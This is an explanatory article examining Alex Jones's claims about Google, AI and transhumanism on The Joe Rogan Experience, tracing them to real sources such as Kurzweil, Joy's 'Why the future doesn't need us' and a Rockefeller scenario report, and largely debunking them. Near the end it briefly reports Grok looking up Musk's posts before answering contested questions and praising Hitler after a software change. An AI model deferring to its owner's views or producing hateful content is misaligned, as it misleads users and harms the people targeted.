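# Alex Jones's claims about AI and transhumanism on The Joe Rogan Experience

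## Who are Alex Jones and Joe Rogan, and what did they record together?

Alex Jones is an American broadcaster who has spent about three decades telling audiences that a hidden elite stages terrorist attacks and is working towards a world government. Joe Rogan is an American comedian who hosts *The Joe Rogan Experience*, one of the most popular podcasts in the world. Jones was Rogan's guest on three numbered episodes, in 2017, 2019 and 2020. In the 2019 and 2020 episodes, he said that Google and this elite were building artificial intelligence to control, absorb or replace people. His account is hard to judge largely because it mixes real companies and published ideas with an alleged secret plot.

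### Jones and Infowars

Jones was born in Dallas in 1974. An Austin radio station fired him in the mid-1990s, and he began broadcasting from home on his own website, Infowars, whose domain name cost him $9, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026). By 2010 he had more than 60 employees. He claimed, among other things, that the US government was behind, or had failed to stop, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Infowars first sold Jones's conspiracy films by mail order. Later, nearly all of its income came from dietary supplements that Jones pitched on air, so he had a commercial reason to keep the audience alarmed and listening.

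In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 first graders and six educators at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Jones falsely told his audience that "crisis actors" had staged the massacre to win more gun control, a claim that ruined him. He eventually conceded under oath that the shooting happened. Relatives of the dead testified that his followers had sent them death and rape threats and harassed them in person. Jones argued that nobody had proved a link between him and those acts.

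On 6 August 2018, Facebook, Apple, YouTube and Spotify took down Jones's material, citing their rules on hate speech and harassment. His main YouTube channel had 2.4 million subscribers. Twitter banned him a month later, and PayPal stopped processing Infowars payments soon after. These removals, usually called deplatforming, made Rogan's invitation in February 2019 more significant, because Jones could no longer run his own YouTube channel and an appearance on Rogan's let him reach that audience again. Elon Musk let Jones back onto Twitter in December 2023, after buying the company.

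Sandy Hook families began suing Jones in Texas and Connecticut in 2018. Courts held him liable by default in three lawsuits because he and his company, Free Speech Systems, had refused to hand over documents, including website analytics and financial records (First Amendment Watch, *Sandy Hook Families Offer To Settle Alex Jones’ Legal Debt*, 2023). The trials therefore had to decide only the damages. The Connecticut case produced a judgment of more than $1.4 billion, which appeals reduced to $1.25 billion, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Jones's appeal in 2025. The Texas award stood at nearly $50 million until 21 August 2026, when a state appeals court applied the legal cap on punitive damages and reduced it to about $6 million. The court left the finding of defamation in place. ABC News reported the next day that the families had yet to collect any money.

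Jones filed for bankruptcy in 2022 and lost Infowars in the liquidation that followed. In April 2026 the satirical publication The Onion announced a deal to turn the site into a comedy outlet. A Texas appeals court blocked the takeover on 30 April, and Infowars went off the air that night. The state's supreme court then refused to lift the orders that kept a court-appointed receiver from leasing Infowars's intellectual property to The Onion, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal*.

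By July a parody InfoWars was running, hosted by the comedian Tim Heidecker. St. Clair thought its ranting was barely distinguishable from the original (*InfoWars is finally back, but not quite as you remember it*, 2026). The Onion's chief executive, Ben Collins, has since been moving it from mockery of Jones towards alternative comedy in general, according to Cobb (*The Onion's New InfoWars Is a Hotbed of Edgy Comedy*, 2026). So new material under the Infowars name may well be a joke at Jones's expense. Jones never stopped broadcasting. He now works under the name Alex Jones Live, and in September he announced in *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (Alex Jones Live, 2026) that he was returning to the Austin studio that had been Infowars's main home for over 15 years.

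### Rogan and his podcast

Rogan was already a stand-up comedian and a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship, a mixed martial arts promotion, when he started the show in December 2009. By early November 2026, it had 2,576 episodes and its YouTube channel had 21 million subscribers. The podcast topped the Spotify and Apple Podcasts charts in October 2020, when Jones made his third appearance, according to the Washington Examiner.

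An episode is an unscripted conversation with one or a few guests, and can last from one hour to more than five. Rogan's producer, Jamie Vernon, sits in and looks things up when Rogan asks. This format suits Jones because he can make many claims before Vernon finds an article about the first, and whether anyone returns to the rest depends on Rogan's patience and mood.

### The three episodes

| Episode | Release | Also taking part | Circumstances |
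|---|---|---|---|
| 911 | Early February 2017 | Eddie Bravo, jiu-jitsu black belt and music producer | Jones got very drunk |
| 1255 | 27 February 2019 | Eddie Bravo | About five hours; the first meeting on air after a public quarrel |
| 1555 | 27 October 2020 | Tim Dillon, comedian | About three hours; Rogan sober for the month, Jones drinking |

The exact release date of episode 911 is the least certain of the three. Knowledge Fight (2017), a podcast dedicated to critiquing Jones's broadcasts, devoted an episode to his drunkenness on episode 911 around the time it was covering Jones's own 6 February show. That timing fits a release in the first days of February.

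The sources differ by a day on the date of episode 1255. The audio listing, The Joe Rogan Experience's *#1255* (2019), is dated 28 February. Dexerto's *Joe Rogan and Alex Jones squash beef with epic five-hour podcast* gives 27 February and reproduces a tweet from that day with a clip of the episode. The clip shows that the video was already out on the 27th, and the 28th is probably when the audio file reached the podcast feeds.

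Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, says episode 1555 was released on YouTube and Spotify on 27 October 2020. That was a Tuesday, which matches the Washington Examiner's description of the episode as a Tuesday podcast.

Jones and Rogan fell out between the first episode and the second. Dexerto traces the quarrel to the 2017 appearance, after which Rogan speculated that Jones had mental health problems and Jones announced that "Jesus told me to destroy Joe Rogan." The quarrel seems to have been at its worst just before the reunion, since the February 2019 listings of Knowledge Fight (2019) include an instalment about Jones feeling that Rogan had been victimising him lately. It is unclear exactly what Rogan had done.

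One of Jones's accusations was that Rogan, an old acquaintance, was a "power source" used by Silicon Valley. He had therefore already included Rogan in the story about technology companies that he later told on the show. They made peace by telephone, and Rogan invited him back as a sign of good faith. On the episode, Rogan led Jones through a public apology over Sandy Hook, and Jones admitted that he had come to see a government plot behind every major event.

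In December 2019, ten months after the reunion, Jones sent Rogan text messages that appear to concern trouble between them caused by Jones's drinking, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Alex Jones Urged Rogan To Host Pro-Rape Extremist* (2023). The messages came too late to explain the quarrel that episode 1255 settled, but they suggest that the friendship was still unsteady between the two episodes about AI.

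By October 2020 Rogan had moved from Los Angeles to Austin, where Jones already worked, and had taken his podcast to Spotify. Vice found the tone of episode 1555 notably different from the earlier appearances, in which Rogan and his guests drank, smoked marijuana and mostly laughed at Jones's theories.

There appears to be no numbered episode with Jones after that one, though two events could be mistaken for one. During episode 1555, Rogan promised that Jones would "pop in, live" on his election-night special the following week. Press reports described this as a plan and don't establish that Jones appeared. The two men did appear together in November 2021, but on *Timcast IRL*, political commentator Tim Pool's show. Jones had asked to join that broadcast and Rogan was a surprise guest, according to an index entry for Timcast IRL (2021).

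The available transcript of episode 1555 is hard to quote accurately. Software generated it from about three hours of overlapping talk, made many errors, and did not mark who was speaking, so a sentence could belong to Rogan, Jones, Dillon or Vernon, who sometimes joins in. They also go through articles that Rogan calls up, and the transcript does not distinguish what they read aloud from their own comments.

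The automatic transcript also loses tone, which makes it harder to tell whether Rogan agreed with something. A host's "yeah" may mean agreement, or only that the guest should continue. A quotation is therefore safe when the recording confirms both the words and the speaker, or when a reporter who watched it wrote the line down. When only the automatic transcript is available, paraphrasing is more honest, though even a paraphrase may attribute the claim to the wrong person.

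### Transhumanism before the podcasts

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as illness, ageing and death, possibly by merging with machines. The related word "posthuman" describes a future being, or era, in which technology has changed humans beyond recognition or replaced them. Jones uses these words for something sinister and concealed, but the movement has always been public. The biologist Julian Huxley brought the word "transhumanism" into modern use in a 1957 essay of that name. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members argued for the idea under their own names. Transhumanism also has prominent opponents, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who in *Foreign Policy* in 2004 nominated it as the world's most dangerous idea.

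The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known living advocate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people would have merged with machine intelligence so thoroughly that life would hardly be comparable to what it was before. In a 2014 TED talk, he predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computing power in the cloud. Google hired him as a director of engineering in December 2012, and he stayed for many years.

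Jones is right that someone senior at Google wants humans to merge with computers, because Kurzweil says so about himself in his published books. But those books contain forecasts and hopes about a technology he expects people to want. Jones also alleges that an organised group intends to impose the change, or to use it against everyone outside the group. Quoting Kurzweil doesn't support that allegation, which would need separate evidence, such as internal documents or testimony from people who took part.

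Jones was making that allegation well before either episode. In 2007 he released *Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement*, a documentary about "globalists," his word for an alleged elite seeking world government. Critics point out that the word also has a history of antisemitic use. The film focuses on the Bilderberg meetings, an annual private conference of politicians and business leaders, and on the history of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. According to its promotional text, once the elite had its world government, it would kill 80 percent of the world's population and use advanced technology to live forever.

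Some of what Jones describes is real. The Bilderberg meetings do take place in private, and eugenics had respectable backers well into the twentieth century, including the biologist Julian Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Jones adds the claim that there is a plan to kill most of humanity, but neither the meetings nor Huxley's record is evidence of one.

*Endgame* came out five years before Google hired Kurzweil and more than eleven years before episode 1255. By 2019, Jones was applying its story of an elite with a secret technology of immortality to Google and AI. That story is broad enough to fit almost any later news about computers or medicine, from any company, so the fit is weak evidence of foresight.

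## What did Jones say in 2019 about Google and AI?

In episode 1255 Jones told Rogan and Bravo that Google was building an artificial intelligence out of its own users, and that it would end free will before anyone noticed. The passage takes up a few minutes of a very long conversation. It is more orderly than most of the talk around it, and it can be laid out as an argument:

1. The elites want "transcendence". They plan to gather the best minds into a "breakaway civilization", merge with machines and leave the rest of humanity behind as a failed species.
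2. Google's founders set out to build a giant artificial system, and Jones's sources told him so before the public knew.
3. The first true AI will be a "hive mind", made from the activity of billions of people whose phones and household devices connect them to it.
4. Because it takes in everyone's thoughts as they occur, it will predict what comes next, like a "crystal ball".
5. Whoever can see the future can add a stimulus beforehand, and so choose the future.
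6. People will lose their free will through small daily decisions that the system has already shaped. At no point will they knowingly agree to plug in.
7. A human resistance is already trying to shut the system down and force a debate about where humanity should go.

Jones speaks fast and abandons sentences halfway, so anyone who needs more than these catchphrases should take the wording from the recording.

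Jones had said much of this before. In a broadcast from the last year of Barack Obama's presidency, he described an "algorithm of tyranny" that could predict the future, according to The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan*. Salon (2017) reported that in September 2017 he said a computer was already setting people against one another over race and culture, and was bringing in "artificial stimuli" to make the conflict worse. The stimulus, an idea that also appears in his account of Google, was Muslim immigration in the 2017 version.

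### The elite's escape plan

Some very rich people openly want to merge with machines. A few months before the episode, Musk said in a television interview that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI (Axios' *Elon Musk*). Kurzweil had been forecasting a merger for years, and The Irish Times (2025) calls the idea quasi-religious, which is close to what Jones means by transcendence. But Musk was recommending the merger for humanity in general, and neither he nor Kurzweil proposed that a chosen few should leave everyone else behind.

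Jones later gave a milder description of these circles that, if accurate, weakens the idea that they are cover for a breakaway civilisation. He said that closed life-extension meetings are held in big cities a couple of times a year, and that most of the people who go are "not bad people" and simply want to live forever. He named the actor William Shatner and Rogan himself among those who attend, in remarks that appear in Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk “more and more is joining our team”*.

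Fukuyama raised a related and serious worry in 2004. He argued that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism, because people who could afford to enhance themselves might claim greater rights than those who could not. High prices and weak laws would be enough to cause this, without any conspiracy.

### Google's beginnings

Larry Page and Sergey Brin began their search engine as graduate students at Stanford University in 1996 and formed Google in 1998. Their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, describes ranking web pages by the links that point to them. According to the paper, the work was part of a digital library project supported by the National Science Foundation, with further money from NASA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The journalist Jeff Nesbit reported in Quartz in 2017 that a programme run for the US intelligence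 agencies had also supported Brin's research.

The security state did help pay for the research behind Google. It funded work on finding things in very large collections of data, and the students then published that work. DARPA has funded a lot of American computer science, including the network that became the internet, and a grant doesn't prove who directs a company twenty years later.

Jones's claims about AI are better supported. In an interview in October 2000, Page said that artificial intelligence would be "the ultimate version of Google", a search engine that understood everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted, but that the company was nowhere near it. In *The Inevitable* (2016), the writer Kevin Kelly recalls that when he asked Page around 2002 why anyone needed another free search engine, Page replied that Google was really making an AI. In 2004 Brin told Newsweek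 that people would be better off with the world's information attached directly to their brains. By 2019 Google also owned DeepMind, a laboratory whose stated aim was general artificial intelligence.

These remarks support much of what Jones said about Google's ambitions. He did not need secret sources to learn of them, since Page had told an interviewer much the same thing more than eighteen years earlier. But Page was describing a better search engine, not the machine for absorbing its users that Jones describes.

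### A mind made of people

The idea of a hive mind was also public by 1995. In a *Wired* article from that year, quoted in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, the psychologist Robert Epstein imagined AIs connected to each other almost around the clock. He said they would be separate in one sense and whole in another, so that people would be dealing with "a world mind". Jones's version differs from Epstein's by including human brains in the network.

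Real AI systems do depend on human activity on an enormous scale. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained to guess the next word in text that people wrote. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each guess, over trillions of words, until it guesses well. Search engines learn from which results people click. People sometimes do this work without realising it. After Google bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009, millions of people helped digitise scanned books by typing out words from them to prove that they were human.

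The closest match to what Jones described is a method Google announced in 2017 for its phone keyboard. Each phone uses what its owner types to work out small corrections to a shared prediction model, then sends them to Google, which averages them with corrections from many other phones. It is fair to describe this as heading toward billions of connected people improving one system through their daily habits.

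But the system receives keystrokes and clicks, and has no access to thoughts that people never type. Jones said the machine would have living neurons and a psychic link to its users, but the system has neither. This matters for the rest of his argument, because a machine that works from partial traces of behaviour will make partial predictions.

### From prediction to control

Everything Jones says after the crystal ball depends on the inference that if Google can predict what people will do, it can decide what they do. The inference doesn't follow as he states it, since a weather forecaster can predict rain without being able to cause it. If the crystal ball shows what will happen whatever anyone does, nobody can use it to change anything. If the future does depend on what Google does, a forecast alone isn't enough to control it. The machine must also predict how people would react to each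 thing Google might show them, and it needs a way to show it to them.

Google does have both of those things to some degree, so the inference is better than it first looks. It controls what appears on a screen that people consult many times a day, and it constantly runs experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a page. It once tested 41 shades of blue to find the one that drew the most clicks on links. Google can therefore use prediction and experiment to steer clicks, though only modestly. As early as 1998, Page and Brin warned in a paper that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and against the needs of users.

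Experiments can test whether the same method can take over people's beliefs. Jones's claim is hard to test by observation alone, because if the control is unnoticeable, people can always treat the fact that nobody notices it as confirmation. Researchers can avoid this problem by exposing one randomly chosen group to the influence and comparing it with a group they left alone, which can reveal an effect even if nobody notices the influence.

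The evidence most favourable to Jones comes from Epstein, who later became one of Google's fiercest critics. In 2015 he and Ronald Robertson published experiments in which undecided voters used a mock search engine that ranked pages in favour of one candidate. The biased rankings shifted their preferences by 20 per cent or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias. But the setting was artificial, and in several of the experiments the voters were Americans choosing between Australian politicians they knew almost nothing about. The experiments also did not test whether Google had ranked pages this way.

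Chatbots can also change political opinions, though the measured effect is far from ending anyone's free will. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

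Jones also assumes that a system that knows a person's hopes and dreams can sway that person at will. Argyle et al. (2025) tested a modest form of this by having AI tailor political messages to individuals. The messages changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that tailored messages worked much better than a generic one. This suggests that most of the effect came from the argument itself.

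Elsewhere in the episode, Jones suggested that mind control hardly needs a computer. After claiming to be 6 per cent Comanche, he said that Native Americans were easy to mind-control. When Indian Country Today covered the remark, he replied by email that he had been speaking in general about peoples who fall into "group-think", including Germans, Chinese and Vietnamese. He seems to have believed that whole nations already behave as hive minds, which may be why he thought a search engine could so easily become a collective mind.

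People were already resisting Google over AI in 2018, including some of its own employees. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. They objected publicly, in the newspapers, to a specific military use of AI that journalists could document.

### What the aliens add

Jones presented his claims about Google as part of a much larger story. He said that beings from a lower dimension are at war with humanity because humans have free will, and that the elites who want to shed their humanity are on the wrong side. The Brogan Report's *Episode 1255*, an anonymous critique, notes that he called the global elite "psychic vampires." The larger story supplies a motive missing from his claims about technology by explaining why elites would want to abolish free will when they could simply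 get richer. It also turns a dispute about data and advertising into one about the soul.

Jones said that rogue intelligence agencies had an "alien base" in San Francisco, where "astronaut-level people" took enormous doses of psychedelic drugs such as DMT, met aliens and made "intergalactic deals". In some cases, he said, staff stopped a participant's heart for five minutes and pumped oxygen into the blood. These details come from Marijuana Moment's *Alex Jones Says Secret Government Program Uses Psychedelics To Communicate With Aliens*. Jones claimed to have spoken to hundreds of people in the military and the CIA about the programme but named none of them. He refused to describe the deals because, he said, "you get killed for this stuff". He said that he had never taken DMT himself.

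No listener could check any of this. Many of Jones's claims about Google can be tested, and some are true, but he attributed both sets of claims to the same unnamed sources. A listener who learns that Page did want to build an AI may then trust those sources about San Francisco too.

### How Rogan and Bravo responded

Rogan pushed back on Jones's claim about aliens. He pointed out that people who take high doses of psychedelics commonly feel they have communicated with something else, and asked whether that something is inside the psyche or whether the drug opens "a chemical doorway". *Computational spirits*, a neuroscientific review of such encounters, cites an analysis of 3,778 DMT reports posted on Reddit, 45 per cent of which mentioned entities. People described aliens (16 per cent) about as often as deities (17 per cent). The analysis itself, *Phenomenology and content of the inhaled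 N, N-dimethyltryptamine (N, N-DMT) experience*, put the rate of communication with these entities at 75 per cent. It also discusses a possible cause in the brain, in which the cortex loses its usual control over activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory.

If ordinary users so often meet talking beings, Jones's astronauts would tell the same stories whether or not the aliens existed. Rogan did not draw that conclusion. He allowed that the doorway might be real, and Jones answered that the process went "even deeper".

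The Brogan Report judges Rogan more harshly and says that the interdimensional claims met no meaningful resistance. Rogan's question about the psyche counts against that verdict, and the report is not fully reliable, since it places a 2021 court ruling against Jones before the episode. Its broader complaint, that Rogan voiced occasional doubt but let most claims pass, is harder to dismiss. Rogan could be blunt, though. EssentiallySports reports that he told Jones, apparently while they discussed Sandy Hook, that Jones says some silly things. Bravo challenged Jones less. He is known for promoting flat-Earth claims, and according to The Brogan Report he joined Jones in casting doubt on the moon landings.

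The two men's reaction to the Google passage is much less well documented, because early coverage concentrated on the aliens, the mind-control remark and the apology over Sandy Hook. Musk had told Rogan in episode 1169, in September 2018, that he had warned Obama, Congress and a meeting of all 50 governors about AI, and that nobody seemed to realise where it was going. According to Sportskeeda, Rogan and Musk agreed that AI would overtake humans as the dominant species. Jones's claim that a technology company was building something dangerous was a wilder version of what Rogan had already accepted from Musk.

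Rogan seems to have given Jones the most credit when an article supported his claims. Jones cited a report in *MIT Technology Review* that American researchers had established about 20 pregnancies with pig-human or sheep-human embryos, and the figure was accurate. He left out that the researchers hoped to grow organs for transplant and brought none of the animals to term. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, Rogan texted Jones in December 2019 that he had credited Jones with being right, giving animal hybrids as the example.

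## What did Jones claim in 2020, and how did Rogan answer?

In episode 1555, a week before the 2020 presidential election, Jones told Rogan that powerful people had decided to phase humanity out and that corporations would turn people into silicon. He cited public essays and reports, whereas in 2019 he had credited unnamed sources for much of what he said about Google. Rogan pulled up several of Jones's sources during the show and, according to Vice, argued that Jones was misrepresenting them. The documents are real, but Jones presented the imagined scenarios, fears and hopes in them as plans a group had decided to carry out.

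### Utopians, driverless cars and silicon

The discussion of AI began about an hour into the episode (1:00 in the automatic transcript), with Google's utopians and driverless cars. Jones distrusted the utopians, and Rogan defended the engineers' motives.

Motives are hard to check, but driverless cars now have a safety record. Google's driverless car project became Waymo, a separate company also owned by Alphabet. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared human drivers with Waymo cars that had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025. They found that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. But 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths, because human drivers in America average little more than one death per 100 million miles.

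The cars have also made mistakes that a careful driver would not. In autumn 2025, school officials in Austin, where Jones and Rogan both work, reported that Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses at least 19 times. Waymo recalled its software that December. The utopians do have a good case on injuries so far.

At 1:04 Jones spoke of a "post human era" and of corporations that would "make us silicon". Some technologists want this for themselves. The computer designer Danny Hillis once said that he was fond of his body but would take one made of silicon if it let him live to 200. Bill Joy repeated the remark in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay that Jones also used as a source. Jones recast this personal choice as something corporations would do to everybody, but Joy describes no company that intends to do so.

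### Kirsch's essay

The newest text Jones cited was Adam Kirsch's *Looking Forward to the End of Humanity* (2020), a four-month-old essay that introduced transhumanism to *Wall Street Journal* readers in the first summer of the pandemic. The title sounds sinister, and Jones used the essay as evidence of the plot he alleged. Rogan thought it painted a "rosy picture". The essay's ending fits neither reading.

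Kirsch does begin with optimists. He quotes Bill Maris, the founder of Google Ventures, who said in 2015 that living to 500 was possible, and he lists Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk among the investors in life-extension research. He describes tiny robots that would repair cells from inside, and the more distant hope of copying the brain's wiring into a computer so the mind could run there indefinitely. The "end" in his title means that humans would no longer be a species that has to fall ill and die.

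Kirsch then considered who would get these things. During the lockdowns, people who worked with words and numbers could stay at home, while people who stocked shelves or nursed the sick risked infection. He feared that technology would widen this gap until a working class with vulnerable bodies served a "virtual elite" living in safety. He compared this with the American Civil War, when a man could pay a substitute to take his place in the draft. He concluded that the result could be a "dystopia" if some people escape death sooner than others.

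Like Fukuyama's worry about enhancement, this idea resembles Jones's breakaway civilisation but does not require conspirators. Kirsch also thought the pandemic might speed up transhumanism, because people who have seen how fragile their bodies are may listen to an offer of escape. Jones went much further, saying on the show that elites were using Covid-19 to "reorganize society". But a movement can gain from a disaster without having caused it, just as Amazon's sales grew in 2020 without Amazon having caused the pandemic.

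Some writers do welcome humanity's disappearance, and Kirsch later wrote a book about them, *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). The book covers two groups who welcome the end of humanity's reign on earth, according to *A World Beyond Us*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The first group, the "Anthropocene antihumanists", has more in common with environmental activists who predict doomsday than with Google engineers.

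Transhumanists also find human nature inadequate, but they look to technology to improve it, and some of them work to keep humanity alive. In The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, Kirsch counts the philosopher Toby Ord among them. Ord estimates about a one in six chance that humanity will destroy itself in the next hundred years, and he wrote a book urging people to prevent it.

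### "They're not trying to kill us"

At 1:08, Jones said the decision to phase people out had already been made, and he treated Joy's essay as a report of billionaires making it. Rogan answered, "They're not trying to kill us."

Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and his essay does open with an informal meeting. In the autumn of 1998, he was sitting in a hotel bar at a technology conference with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil said humans would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. They made no decisions, but Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, and Joy found one passage especially troubling.

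The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, and then considers two possibilities:

- **The machines decide.** People hand over more and more decisions because the machines' choices turn out better. Eventually society is too complicated to run without them, and switching them off would amount to suicide.
- **A small elite keeps control.** It no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite "may simply decide to exterminate the mass of humanity". A humane one might push down the birth rate until most people die out. An elite of kindly liberals might keep everyone fed, busy and medicated, with about as much freedom as domestic animals.

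The "decision" Jones described probably comes from the line about the ruthless elite. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, wrote that line. He was not an insider, and he was speculating about what an elite might do in one possible future if it were ruthless. Kurzweil quoted the passage, and Joy took it from Kurzweil. When Jones used it on Rogan's show, it was no longer conditional.

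Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. Unlike Jones, who was afraid of a powerful few, Joy feared most that too many people would have the power to destroy. He worried that engineered organisms, microscopic machines and robots would be able to copy themselves, and that individuals or small groups would then need only knowledge to cause mass destruction.

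Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. He wanted inspections to enforce it and an ethical oath for scientists and engineers, and he was encouraged that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Joy was pleading with his own profession to stop this research, so his essay is poor evidence that its richest members had agreed on extermination.

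Rogan's reply is a fair answer to Jones, but it doesn't answer Joy. In the first of Kaczynski's possibilities, people become dependent on machines because each step is convenient, and nobody is trying to kill anyone. Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to compete for matter and energy until ordinary people could no longer afford to live. People could die that way without anyone wanting them dead. Jones came close to this idea in 2019, when he said that people would lose their free will through small daily decisions, but in 2020 he blamed a deliberate choice.

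### The "Lock Step" search

Jones made the same mistake about Covid-19, and an on-air search caught part of it. He said elites were using the virus to set up a "global police state", and he relied on the Rockefeller Foundation's *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development* (2010). One of its four stories, "Lock Step", does involve a pandemic.

A search during the show did not find the words "police state", which don't appear in the Lock Step story. The audience also heard a line from Snopes' *Was the COVID-19 Pandemic Planned in Rockefeller’s ‘Operation Lockstep’?* (2020), which traces the rumour about a supposed manual called "Operation Lockstep" to a "small grain of truth". No such manual exists. The rumour was still circulating the following summer, when Kertscher (2021) rated a version of it false in *2010 Rockefeller Foundation report does not show that the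 COVID-19 was planned*.

Searching for a phrase can miss the same idea in other words, and here it was a little unfair to Jones, because calling the world of "Lock Step" a police state is not much of an exaggeration. In it, a flu from wild geese kills 8 million people in seven months of 2012. Governments make people wear masks, and they check temperatures at the doors of supermarkets and train stations. Leaders keep these powers after the pandemic fades and add biometric identity cards, and airports scan travellers' brains for signs of "antisocial intent".

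Treating the story as a plan is a mistake. It is one of four futures that the foundation and its consultants created by combining two things they were unsure of, how closely countries would cooperate and how well societies would adapt to change. In another, governments work together successfully, and in a third they weaken while criminals thrive. No elite could be planning all four, because they contradict one another. The writers describe them as "stories, not forecasts".

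"Lock Step" doesn't describe a world government either. Its strongly national governments fight over encryption standards and split the internet into separate networks, and by 2026 protesters have brought down the government of Nigeria. Many governments also turn away foundations that promote universal rights, so if the scenario were a plan, the Rockefeller Foundation would have been planning to restrict its own work.

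### Merging with machines

When the conversation returned to merging with machines at 2:33, Rogan pushed back much less and called a merger close to inevitable. He had some reason to expect one soon. In May 2020, Musk had told him on the show that Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, might put a device in a person within a year. Neuralink first implanted a device in a person in January 2024.

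Neuralink makes a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer. A surgical robot inserts 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, into the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads detect the firing of nearby neurons. Software matches patterns of firing to intended movements, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor on a screen by trying to move a hand. In the first patient, many of the threads slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers adjusted the software to recover the lost control. By January 2026 the company had 21 people in its trials.

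The link is valuable to those people, but it is far from a merger. The implant reads movement signals from a small patch of the brain. It doesn't give its user a machine's knowledge or connect one mind to another. Healthy people would have to accept brain surgery for something a phone already does fairly well. Better implants may make the surgery worthwhile for them, so Rogan could still turn out to be right, but calling a merger "inevitable" was a strong claim in 2020 and still is.

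Jones said that AI was nowhere near an ant's brain. If he meant reasoning or language, he was wrong at the time. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 a few months earlier, and it could write a passable news article. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard. His claim is more defensible if he meant controlling a body. With about 250,000 neurons and very little energy, an ant can cross rough ground, find food and get home, which no robot of its size can do.

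The remark is also hard to reconcile with what Jones said in 2019, because a machine less intelligent than an ant could not absorb billions of minds and foresee the future. He could reply that the main danger was always the people who own the machine rather than the machine itself. He made a similar argument a little later, which was his best of the night.

### An AI to stop people saying Trump had won

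At 2:37, Jones said an AI system would stop people from saying that Donald Trump had won. The election was a week away, so his claim was soon tested.

Part of it was already public, because Facebook in September and Twitter in early October had announced that they would label posts by candidates who declared victory too soon. Trump declared victory on election night and kept saying he had won after the count showed he had lost. Twitter reported that it labelled about 300,000 tweets between 27 October and 11 November, roughly 0.2 per cent of all tweets about the election. It hid 456 of them behind a warning and limited how people could share them. Facebook used image-matching software to find copies of material that fact-checkers had marked as false. From 9 December 2020 until June 2023, YouTube's policy was to remove new videos alleging that widespread fraud had changed the result.

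Jones was right that technology companies would act against such claims, partly with automated tools. That gave a few private firms a lot of power over an argument about an election, and Rogan shared Jones's worry about that kind of power. But people wrote the rules, the usual penalty in November was a label, and the claim spread anyway. Years later, most Republicans still told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately.

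### Who programs the machine?

Between 2:47 and 2:51, Jones and Rogan discussed whether technology could free people from greed. Rogan appears to have argued that it could, though the two talked over each other. Jones said that technology serves whoever programs it.

Jones has the stronger argument in this exchange. Anyone who built a device to remove greed would have to decide what counts as greed and whose to remove first, while still being greedy themselves. A small example of this problem came in July 2025, when users noticed that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as Israel and Palestine.

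That same month xAI had to apologise because Grok had praised Hitler after a change to its software. A company that trains a chatbot on vast amounts of text can steer its behaviour but can't specify every answer. Owners therefore have more influence over these systems than anyone else, but they don't control them as fully as Jones supposed.

This leads to his strongest point, that the public has very little say in what technologists build. Joy had made the same complaint twenty years earlier, writing that corporations were developing the new technologies almost entirely for profit, with far too little public discussion, and that the world was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Jones shares Joy's alarm about control, but Joy was alarmed partly because there was no plan.

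The public can have little say over technology such as driverless cars. Since 2017 Texas law has barred cities from regulating them, so Austin's council could not set its own rules when Waymo's cars began passing school buses. The state legislature did not vote to make operators get state authorisation until 2025. Neuralink faced stricter regulation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which turned down its first request for human trials before approving them in 2023. OpenAI needed no such permission to release ChatGPT in 2022. None of this requires a secret group, and people who reject Jones's story about extermination can reasonably object to how little say the public has.

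### Rogan as a fact-checker

Rogan handled Jones better in this episode than his reputation suggests. He asked for evidence, had sources shown on screen while Jones was still talking, and rejected the claim that engineers wanted people dead.

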